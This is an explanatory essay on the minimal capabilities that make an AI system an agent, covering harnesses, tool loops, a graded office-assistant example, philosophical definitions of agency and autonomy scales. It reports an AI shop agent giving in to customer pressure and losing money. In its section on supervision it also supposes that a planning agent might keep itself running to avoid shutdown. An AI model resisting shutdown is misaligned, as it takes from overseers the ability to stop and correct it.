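# The minimal capabilities that make an AI system an autonomous actor

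## What does an AI agent have that a chatbot lacks?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions that affect its surroundings. Chess engines and self-driving cars fit that description, but most people now use the term for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that can act through other software. It may search files, send messages, run code or spend money. Businesses already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write programs, and individuals can give them open-ended tasks.

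A chatbot may run on the same model and do none of this. A person types a question, the model returns text, and nothing more happens until the person types again. A person also has to carry out whatever the text recommends. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that existing AI rules assume a system affects the world only through its human users. That assumption does not hold for agents. To identify the least a system needs before people have reason to use, supervise and regulate it as an actor, and not only as a tool, we have to look at what the system does.

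### From text to action

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. It cannot open a calendar, but it can write a line in an agreed format that names a calendar search and the dates to look up. Separate software, which engineers call the harness, can detect that line, run the search and feed the result back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the harness as the component that translates the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes of those actions back into inputs. It uses a separate term, "scaffold", for added tools and memory, though in common use "harness" covers both.

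The functions that the model can call through the harness are its tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change something: they send an email, say, or update a customer's record. (One agent can also serve as a tool for another.)

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, explains how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. The same mechanism can handle office work. Suppose a user types, "Answer Maria's email about meeting next week." The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the model may do, and the user's sentence. It sends this to the model, which returns a request to search the mailbox for Maria's latest message. The harness runs the search, adds the email to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole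 text back. The model then returns a request for next week's calendar. The harness fetches the calendar, adds it to the prompt, and sends everything a third time. This time the model returns an ordinary message, a draft reply offering Tuesday at ten. Because the message contains no tool request, the harness ends the turn and returns control to the user.

This cycle of reading the situation, acting through a tool and observing the result is the agent loop. Reid and colleagues treat it as the defining feature of an agent. The loop lets the system change course. Nobody set the order of the searches in advance, so if Maria's email had called off the meeting, a competent model would have skipped the pointless second search.

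The model keeps nothing from one round to the next, so Codex sends the full history with every request. This growing transcript is the agent's short-term memory. It is limited by the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and when the transcript passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anything an agent must remember for weeks has to be stored in notes or files that the harness lets it write and search.

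Something must also start the loop. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents that begin with a command from a human user or a discussion with one, but a timer or an incoming email can also supply the first message without a human user. Developers usually set a stopping condition too, such as a maximum number of rounds.

A harness around a weak model makes a poor agent. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to training, in which developers reward models for completing tasks whose results a program can check. They caution that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a person had produced them. The same applies to verbs such as "choose" and "decide" when the subject is a machine.

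### The mailbox assistant

The table lists five versions of an imaginary office assistant to show what each of these parts contributes. Each version has more agency, the capacity to act towards goals, than the one above it.

| Version | What it does | What starts it | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts a reply to an email | The user's request | Text only: the chatbot baseline |
| B | Searches mail and calendar, then drafts | The user's request | Tools for reading, and a loop |
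| C | Arranges a meeting, exchanging messages with other people for days | One instruction, then each incoming reply | Tools that affect others, lasting memory, persistence |
| D | Goes through the inbox and decides which messages need action | A timer | Starting without a request, and choosing the task |
| E | Keeps clients happy, sets its own subgoals and spends money | A timer, or a step in its own plan | An open-ended goal, and resources |

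With A and B, the user still sends the email. B can misread the calendar and has access to a good deal of private correspondence, but the user can catch its mistakes before they reach anyone else. C is the first version whose errors can affect other people before the user sees them. C must also keep pursuing its goal as circumstances change. If one participant declines and the only free room is taken, it must propose another time while keeping track of what it offered days earlier.

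In D the user no longer picks the task. Someone set the timer, so everything the assistant does follows from a human decision, but nobody asked for the particular message it sends to a supplier at seven in the morning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found examples of such systems in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, including regular "heartbeat" checks on computer systems and agents that watch a mailbox and alert staff to urgent business messages. Claude rated how independently each group of agents seemed to work on a scale from 1 to 10, and the mailbox watchers averaged 7.5. These ratings are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute measurements, and Anthropic could not tell which actions in the sample were simulations.

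E's goal, "keep clients happy", has no end point that anyone can check, unlike D's goal of putting a meeting in the diary. The assistant therefore has to work out for itself what would serve the goal, and may adopt aims that no person stated, such as sending a progress report, offering a discount or giving a hamper at Christmas.

The nearest real case may be the office shop that Anthropic had Claude run in 2025, which Gardhouse and colleagues retell. Anthropic told Claude to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks and adjusted its stock to demand. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss. At one point it proposed to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic tried again months later with improved models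 and a second agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices got much better, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These were single trials, and newer models have since surpassed the ones used, so they are weak evidence about how well a version E would do now. They do show that a company can build one and let it spend money before it can do so competently.

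### Capability, permission, autonomy and consciousness

The shop had more permission than capability. People easily mix up permission and capability, and they mix up both with autonomy and, most confusingly, with consciousness.

Capability is what a system can do, which depends on the model and the tools around it, while permission is what its operators allow. Some permissions exist only as text, such as the instructions in Codex's prompt about when to ask the user before running a command. Software enforces others. Codex's sandbox, for example, limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. If the prompt tells version B not to send mail, the restriction works only if the model complies, but if the harness has no tool for sending mail, the model cannot send any. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers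 must enforce their own limits.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval while it works. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design, rather than as a fixed property of the model. If version C needed the user's approval for each outgoing message, it would lose nearly all its autonomy with no change in capability. OpenAI advises this kind of human oversight for high-risk actions, such as large refunds and payments, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. A cautious office could therefore let version E plan freely but require a signature for every purchase. Some writers grade autonomy in numbered levels, but on any scale the grade describes the whole deployment.

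Anthropic concluded from its data on coding agents that people grant models less latitude than the models can handle, the reverse of what happened in the shop. All five versions of the mailbox assistant could run on the same model, so testing that model's ability would not show which version an office had installed.

Consciousness concerns whether a system has any experience from within, and sentience concerns whether such experience feels good or bad. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates both from functional capacities such as spatial orientation or the ability to model other minds, which could in principle exist without any experience. Most animals, in turn, do badly on tests of modelling other minds but are plausibly sentient. People can usefully say that a thermostat turns on the heating when it "finds" the room too cold without implying that it has an inner life. *Before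 the Choice* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a much richer ability, the representation of future consequences, which need not involve subjective experience either.

Few specialists think present systems are conscious, but many take the prospect seriously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. An office with a version E on its payroll system cannot wait for that question to be settled, because the assistant can empty the account whether or not it feels anything. Whether a system is an actor, in the sense that matters for using, supervising and regulating it, depends on capability, permission and autonomy.

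### One word, several definitions

The people who build agents disagree about what the word means. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes that a task gets done for someone without that person's help. Anthropic's guide defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they do the task. The guide contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer has set the sequence of steps in code.

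The two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose version B's code always searches the mailbox, then the calendar, and then calls the model for a draft. Anthropic calls that a workflow, and it becomes an agent once the model chooses the searches. Under OpenAI's short definition, it is unclear whether either version is an agent, since the user still has to send the email. A rigid script that reads refund claims overnight and pays them fits OpenAI's short definition because it accomplishes a task independently on somebody's behalf, but Anthropic would still call it a workflow. Later in its guide, OpenAI moves closer to Anthropic's definition by requiring that the model control the execution and by excluding simple chatbots.

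Neither company always uses the same wording. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* adds planning, a goal and guardrails set by humans. For its study of customers' agents, Anthropic counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which would make the rigid version B an agent after all. It chose this definition because it can count tool calls but cannot see how its customers build their systems or reliably link their separate requests into sessions. The study therefore examined actions one at a time and could not follow how they built up into longer sequences. In *Building effective agents*, a blog post on Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who talk about agents seem to assume that everyone shares their definition, and praises the guide for stating its own.

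Loose use of the word "agent" undermines evaluation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps and one that adapts over time may all carry the same label, though each needs different tests. A high score for version B on picking the right search would be weak evidence that version C recovers when a participant drops out. The confusion also causes problems for users. The paper cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

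In law, the definition of "agent" can decide whether someone has any duties. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by not using the word. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates "AI systems", a category that includes agents, and that an agent's obligations depend on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. A version C that arranges client lunches might share nearly all its code with one that ranks job applicants and books their interviews, but the second falls in the Act's high-risk class because of what it does to applicants.

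A rule that did name agents would have to pick a boundary, and each candidate handles some cases awkwardly. Nannini and colleagues list changing something outside itself as a characteristic of an agent, which would exclude version B because it only reads and drafts. Anthropic's tool-based definition would include both B and E. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents as systems that pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". If a legislature copied that phrase into a statute, the owner of a version E system might try to avoid the category by adding an approval button that people press without reading what they are approving.

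## What is the least a system needs to count as an agent, and must it have experience?

Companies that build agents define the word to fit their products. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried since the 1990s to find the smallest set of conditions that separates an agent from everything else, but their definitions differ widely. One includes thermostats, and another probably excludes every existing machine. None of the definitions requires an agent to feel anything.

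### From thermostats to bacteria

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent then in use and found that some would count any software as an agent. For instance, a leading textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Every program meets that definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

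Their own, stricter definition requires an agent to be part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later. The agent doesn't have to set this agenda itself. The agenda can be a goal that a designer built in or a drive that an animal evolved.

A payroll program fails this test. It reads the hours worked and prints the cheques, but the cheques do not change the hours it reads next month, and after one run it stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as a person types might pass. A thermostat passes because it reads the temperature and switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it reads next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result as an extreme case, and concede that their class of agents is too large to be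 useful until someone adds further conditions, such as learning.

The thermostat problem is that some definitions of an agent are broad enough to include a thermostat. Nobody supervises a thermostat as an actor, so meeting such a definition is no reason to supervise a system. Stricter definitions differ mainly in what they add to exclude thermostats.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can predict by "the method of attributing belief, desires and rational acumen". Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that quotes him, show how little this definition excludes. They use an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but useless, because we can describe the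 switch more simply by its mechanism. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. A light switch or a thermostat fails this test, but a chess program passes, because a player can predict its next move better by thinking "it is after my queen" than by studying its code.

The drawback is that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on the observer. To someone who had never seen a heating system, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" might be the best available account of a thermostat. Dung replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the patterns in a system's behaviour are objective, whether or not anyone interprets them. Several researchers have tried to turn the idea into formal tests.

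Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a "weak notion" of agency, which they consider relatively uncontentious. It has four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives changes around it and responds in time.
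- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal and does not merely respond.

A stronger notion, common in AI research, adds human concepts such as belief, intention and obligation. In one illustration from 1995, futuristic at the time, an email arrives to say that a conference has accepted the user's paper, and the user's digital assistant, "without prompting", looks up travel options and presents the cheapest and most convenient. This is close to version D of the mailbox assistant, which runs on a timer.

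Requiring pro-activeness is enough to exclude the thermostat. Social ability is harder to defend as a minimum requirement. Requiring it would exclude a program that every night deleted files it classed as redundant without communicating with anyone, even though the program's owner would have more reason than most to monitor it.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines an agent so that software can be a source of good or harm without having a mind. It requires interactivity (the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomy (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features the observer chooses to look at.

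They explain the idea with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of some 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and holds beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the drawn bead from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads of the same colour in its place, and after a win, four. Over enough games, these changes lead Menace to stop losing.

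Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond and make its own moves but not learn. Over a tournament, the same observer would see it improve, and at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who counts its beads sees a fixed bookkeeping rule rather than adaptability. An email filter that learns its owner's preferences is likewise an agent to the owner and a rule-follower to its programmer. Looking inside helps less with language models, because an engineer can print every number in the model and still be unable to say what it will write.

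Dung gives up on a single line and describes each system by a profile on five dimensions.

A system is minimally goal-directed if there are states it tends towards in many situations and returns to when disturbed. A pocket calculator has no such states. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses this to choose its action, whereas a system that runs on habit has only learned which actions usually bring good results.

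To have any autonomy, a system must be able to start acting without being prompted. A television cannot do this, and neither can ChatGPT, which needs a prompt. A system becomes more autonomous as its behaviour depends more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without relying on another party to carry out the action. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. To plan, a system must have learned that an outcome may be worth bringing about only because it makes a later one possible. Intentionality, the most demanding dimension, is acting for reasons. For Dung, a system qualifies if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

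Even a person can be strong in some of these abilities and weak in others. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving the eyes, is plainly an agent and scores high on everything except efficacy. Anyone who makes outward effects a strict condition of agency has to explain this case.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the strictest definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They work in the enactive tradition, a school of cognitive science that explains the mind through a living body's interactions with its surroundings. They complain that most definitions rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without defining them. They set three conditions for agency and show what each excludes.

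The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the boundary. A cell meets this condition because it makes and repairs its own membrane, but a gas in a container does not, because only the container holds it together. People usually count a robot as one thing because its frame holds its parts together and its designer finds the whole useful, but those reasons are not enough to meet the condition.

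Interactional asymmetry means that the system is, at least some of the time, the source of what passes between it and its environment. A kitten that its mother warms benefits from the exchange but does not drive it. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider using energy as the measure, but a gliding bird acts while spending almost none. Statistical measures of cause and effect do not settle it either, since a diver and a person who falls off the same cliff are physically alike for nearly all of the descent. Their solution is to look for a change in the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment:

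dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical, with the system and the environment affecting each other under a set of background conditions. The third is asymmetrical because the system changes some of those conditions, written p, for a limited time, and the environment typically does not. A diver uses their leg muscles to change the condition from "standing on rock" to "falling through air", and gravity then pulls them down. A person who slips also falls, but does not make that change themselves.

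Normativity requires the system to regulate its interaction with its environment by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition because it cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but no norm regulates them, so they are not actions.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it builds itself, drives its own movement, and must find food to go on building itself. In the general, formal definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which would run down without the others, and it adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

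### Where the verdicts differ

Franklin and Graesser themselves judged whether the thermostat is an agent, and Dung discussed the chess program and the chatbot. Most of the other verdicts in the table come from applying the definitions as written. The plain chatbot has no tools and no timer.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Plain chatbot | Mailbox assistant D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes during a game; no if it only analyses positions on request | No: dormant between messages | Yes |
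| Dennett, with the test of economy | No: the mechanism is a simpler explanation | Yes | Yes, if "aims to predict text" is the best account | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No: no initiative, no messages | No: no communication beyond its moves | No: no initiative | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | No: neither autonomous nor adaptive | Only if it learns from its games | No: changes state only when prompted | Yes, if its notes alter how it works |
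| Dung | At most a minimal goal | A goal and perhaps planning; little efficacy | A minimal goal; no autonomy or efficacy | A goal, autonomy, planning and some efficacy; acting for reasons uncertain |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

The thermostat gets in only where a closed loop between sensing and acting is enough. Any demand for initiative or learning removes it.

The chess program's result depends on what counts as its environment. If the environment is the board, each move changes the position the program faces next, just as the heating changes the temperature. If a person feeds it one position at a time and reads off the best move, it resembles the payroll program. Under the adaptability condition, 300 matchboxes full of beads can be an agent, but a fixed program that beats every human player is not one. Requiring learning as a minimum condition therefore excludes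 some very capable systems, though learning is a reasonable thing to care about.

The chatbot falls short of four of the definitions for nearly the same reason, which is that it does nothing until someone types. For Franklin and Graesser it would lack activity over time, under the weak notion it lacks pro-activeness, and for both Dung and Floridi and Sanders it lacks autonomy. Adding a timer would not be enough to satisfy Franklin and Graesser's definition. A chatbot that wrote a poem every hour to a file that nobody opened would start by itself, but nothing it did would affect what it sensed later. Version D's messages do affect what it senses later, because they bring replies that it reads on its next round.

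D passes every functional test, though two points are doubtful. First, Franklin and Graesser, discussing another definition, wondered about a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month, but did not say whether that would make it an agent. D also sleeps between rounds, but unlike the payroll program it reads the results of its own actions. Second, whether D meets the autonomy condition in Floridi and Sanders depends on whether the timer counts as part of the system. If it does, D changes state by itself; otherwise D is responding to a stimulus, like any chatbot. An office that bought the model, harness and timer as one product would naturally count the timer as part of the system.

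Only the enactive definition excludes D outright, because D has no processes that rebuild it and the standard for judging its work comes from the office.

### Must an agent be alive, conscious or free to choose its ends?

That exclusion reflects many philosophers' suspicion that a system such as D only looks like an agent. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish three kinds of agency. Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment. Autonomous agency also requires the ability to set and revise one's own goals, and moral agency makes one answerable to moral requirements. They judge that current AI lacks even basic agency. They argue that a bacterium adjusts continuously to its surroundings, while an AI system optimizes objectives that someone else specified,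 relies on static data and cannot learn from experience as it goes.

That describes a plain chatbot fairly well, but not a version D that notes on Monday that a supplier never answers before noon, and on Tuesday looks for the reply after lunch. The numbers set inside the model during training stay the same, but the behaviour of the whole system changes with experience, and nobody programmed that particular change. The complaint about objectives still applies, because the user wanted the inbox in order and D has no stake in whether it is.

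A bacterium did not choose its drive to survive either, because that drive evolved. Franklin and Graesser treat evolved drives and designed goals alike when deciding what is an agent. The enactive writers are right that the two cases still differ, since a bacterium that finds no food ceases to exist, while a D that misplaces every message harms only the office. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, reports a strong version of this view from Jaeger, who holds that even the simplest organism's behaviour always serves to keep the organism manufacturing itself. Figà-Talamanca argues that a self-driving car that changes its route to refuel is not a counterexample, because the AI system is preserving the car, and itself only in so far as the car keeps running.

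Even so, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent need not be alive. Being alive is sufficient for agency in conditions that call for regulating one's exchanges with the environment, but they allow that self-sustaining networks of brain activity or social habits could also qualify. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions never mention being alive, and uses the enactive approach to ask whether groups, or humans and machines together, can be autonomous agents. A software assistant that earned fees and paid for its own server would come closer to meeting the definition than D does. A regulator who waited for self-maintenance before recognizing a machine as an agent might therefore do so only once the machine had become hard to switch off.

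Requiring consciousness is different from requiring self-maintenance, and the two requirements are hard to combine. Formosa and colleagues think a bacterium can have basic agency without being aware of anything, so they leave open the possibility that a future machine could have basic agency without consciousness. Anyone who requires consciousness for all agency can't count the bacterium, the enactive tradition's best example, as an agent.

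Philosophers who connect agency with consciousness usually mean a more demanding kind of agency. On the standard view of moral agency, which Formosa and colleagues take from Himma, an agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognize moral requirements, and both abilities depend on consciousness. John Searle similarly argued that manipulating symbols by rule is not understanding, using the example of a person who knows no Chinese but produces correct Chinese answers by following instructions in English. Dung assumes that a system could act for reasons without being conscious, but admits that this is controversial and may be false. If the assumption is false, D lacks the most demanding form of agency, but it still chooses messages and sends them.

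Consciousness may matter more to whether anyone can wrong a machine. Formosa and colleagues hold that only a conscious being can be a moral patient, something to which others can owe moral consideration. If so, a future machine might be able to do wrong without being a moral patient.

Requiring an agent to choose its own ends is stricter still. Formosa and colleagues require an autonomous agent to generate and rank its own goals, to have a decent range of options, and to be able to examine and change its values. To illustrate the need for options, they use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink his drop of water now or later, a choice that does not make him the author of his life. They also compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on them that they cannot criticize. All this may be true of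 D. But these are conditions for the full autonomy of a mature human being, and plenty of agents fall short of it. Formosa and colleagues themselves mention a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts with a purpose, and campers guard against it by hanging their food out of reach, even though it deserves no blame.

Figà-Talamanca's objection doesn't depend on life or consciousness. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours, and when an octopus fetches an object, the arm's own nerves determine where it bends. The arm interacts, works without direct control from the brain and adapts its movements, so it appears to meet all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Yet when an arm reaches for a crab, we say that the octopus reached for it. The argument is that the arm's movements make sense only as part of the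 whole animal, and an AI system's behaviour makes sense only as part of the people and institutions that use it. Figà-Talamanca would call the system a scaffold, a responsive piece of the environment that people act through, although it can be hard to say whose action the result is.

The comparison counts against treating D as an independent party. When D emails a supplier, the supplier is right to see the email as coming from the office. But the comparison is a less convincing reason to deny that D is an agent at all, because a purchasing clerk is an agent even though the clerk's emails also make sense only in relation to the firm.

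### Corporations and the functionalist reply

Functionalists answer these objections by saying that a system is an agent because of how its internal states guide its actions, whatever it is made of. Their best evidence is corporations. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that corporations and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that make a difference to the social world. A corporation has no body and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings of its own, but it can sign contracts, be sued, and pursue a policy for decades while its entire staff changes. Floridi and Sanders likewise argue that organizations can play the role of moral agents. People who accept that a company can be an agent cannot deny that an AI system can be one merely because it lacks a body or experience.

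In a later paper, Floridi described large language models as "agency without intelligence". Formosa and colleagues cite the phrase in support of their own view, since Floridi agrees that ChatGPT responds without understanding. But Floridi still regards the models as agents. He holds that a system can act effectively in the world without understanding, so proof that a model understands nothing would not count against its being an agent.

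The comparison with corporations is weak in one respect, because a company consists of people, who are alive, conscious and able to reconsider their aims. When a board closes a profitable line of business because it decides the business is wrong, the board's members do the reflecting. The example therefore shows that an agent need not have experience beyond that of its members, but it does not show that something with no conscious parts, such as D, can be an agent. To show that, functionalists have to rely on simpler cases such as the bacterium, and on the observation that D's behaviour changes when its goal or information changes.

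In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular settings, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside an individual, human or artificial. They cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. If agency is an attribution, they say, it makes no sense to claim that a model has "more" of it than its predecessor. They mainly criticize work by Chan and colleagues on systems with "increasing agency", from which Dung takes the dimensions of efficacy and planning.

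Corporate personhood fits their account well, because a company is a party to contracts only where the law treats it as one. They also see a motive behind the current fashion for the word "agent", since a company can more easily escape blame if the public regards its software as the one that acted. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but not everything about agency is a matter of attribution. Anyone with the log can check whether a system sent a message at seven in the morning without anyone's approval, whatever people call the system. One can also measure how long a system runs before a person looks at it without using the word "agency".

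### Would the objection change how people supervise these systems?

Even if the objectors are right that version D is not an agent, the office needs the same safeguards as it would if D were one. Suppose D misreads an invoice and tells a supplier to cancel an order, and the supplier does. The office then has to decide which messages D may send without approval, who reads the log, how quickly someone must be able to stop the timer, and whether D should be able to cancel orders at all. The answers depend on what D can do, how much harm its mistakes cause, and how soon a person would notice them.

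The objection does affect who takes the blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses their own method to argue against them. It contrasts the user's view of a system with the designer's, and concludes that the designer remains responsible even for an artificial agent that changes its own programming. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Floridi and Sanders separate being a source of harm from being responsible for it, and claim only that software can be the source. On either view, the office would correct or remove D and look elsewhere for the responsible person.

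It also affects how far the office can rely on D's judgement. If Formosa and colleagues are right that such systems cannot examine the values they work from, nobody should expect D to notice that an instruction is unethical and refuse it on reflection. That is a reason to supervise D more closely, even if D is not a real agent.

It would be dangerous for an office to infer from the biological view, on which only living things act to preserve themselves, that D could never do anything to avoid being switched off. As Dung explains, any system that plans can treat one state as a means to another, and staying switched on is a means to almost any task. If D had the goal of clearing the inbox, it might keep its timer running for that reason alone. Experiments must determine whether current systems behave this way, and the answer does not depend on whether they are alive.

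The social view has the most practical consequences because it concerns who gets to decide. Timaite and Castelle favour "social licensing", a form of regulation that starts from the conditions under which people treat a system as an agent and hold it accountable. For the office with the cancelled order, whether a supplier may take D's word as the firm's would become a public question, and the software company could not settle it by labelling its product an "agent".

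## Is there a threshold, or only degrees of autonomy?

The definitions of the 1990s sorted systems into agents and everything else. Newer work on governing AI tends to grade them instead. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
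- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or look a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and takes the notes. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. Many systems could fall between these two, each taking over one more task, and no particular task marks the point where a search engine becomes an agent.

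In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues likewise see "no clear line" between agents and a model such as GPT-4. They say a system's "agenticness" depends on how hard its goals are, how complex an environment it can handle, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it achieves its goals with little supervision. This last component, independent execution, resembles directness of impact but also requires success. Claude had a direct impact when it ran the office shop because it set the prices itself, but it would score worse on independent execution because it lost money.

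Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets a minimum for agency and grades the systems that meet it. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of its situation between interactions. Bent rates systems that meet this minimum as "threshold", "intermediate" or "advanced" on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping a consistent memory over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A personal assistant that manages a calendar, plans trips and makes calls is intermediate on four of them, but only threshold on learning.

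Lassiter and Bent have since collected ways of measuring each dimension. One is the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Suppose an assistant had ten opportunities and made the best use of a tool seven times, misused a tool once and ignored a better one twice. It would score (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. Such an index can rank two assistants, but no score marks the point where a program becomes an agent.

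Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change in its environment with how much that environment matters to people, so complete control of a simulated world and slight influence on the physical world both earn a 3. They apply the scales to four systems, some of them now old:

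| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles do not rank the systems in a single order. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on everything else, and the car scores higher than Claude on two scales and lower on a third. Adding up each row gives totals of 7, 10, 13 and 14, but ranking the systems by these totals assumes that a step of generality is worth the same as a step of efficacy, which nobody has shown.

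### Grading by who does what

An older family of scales grades autonomy alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this family to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank made for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known descendant is the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the car levels to AI systems in general. At L0, a factory arm repeats its movements even if the part is missing. An L1 grammar checker suggests corrections and leaves the decision to the writer. An L2 robot vacuum cleaner covers a room by itself but needs help with new obstacles. At L3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens, so it must judge when to hand back control. An L4 warehouse robot works continuously inside a fence, and supervisors can override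 it. At L5, a system runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without human oversight.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look at the user's role instead. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that receives the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then describe how it would work at five levels:

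- L1, the user as operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps when asked, for instance with a summary.
- L2, collaborator: the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature.
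- L5, observer: the user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Since the agent's abilities stay the same, its developer chooses the level of autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for organizations, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. The capability grade informs the permission grade but does not determine it.

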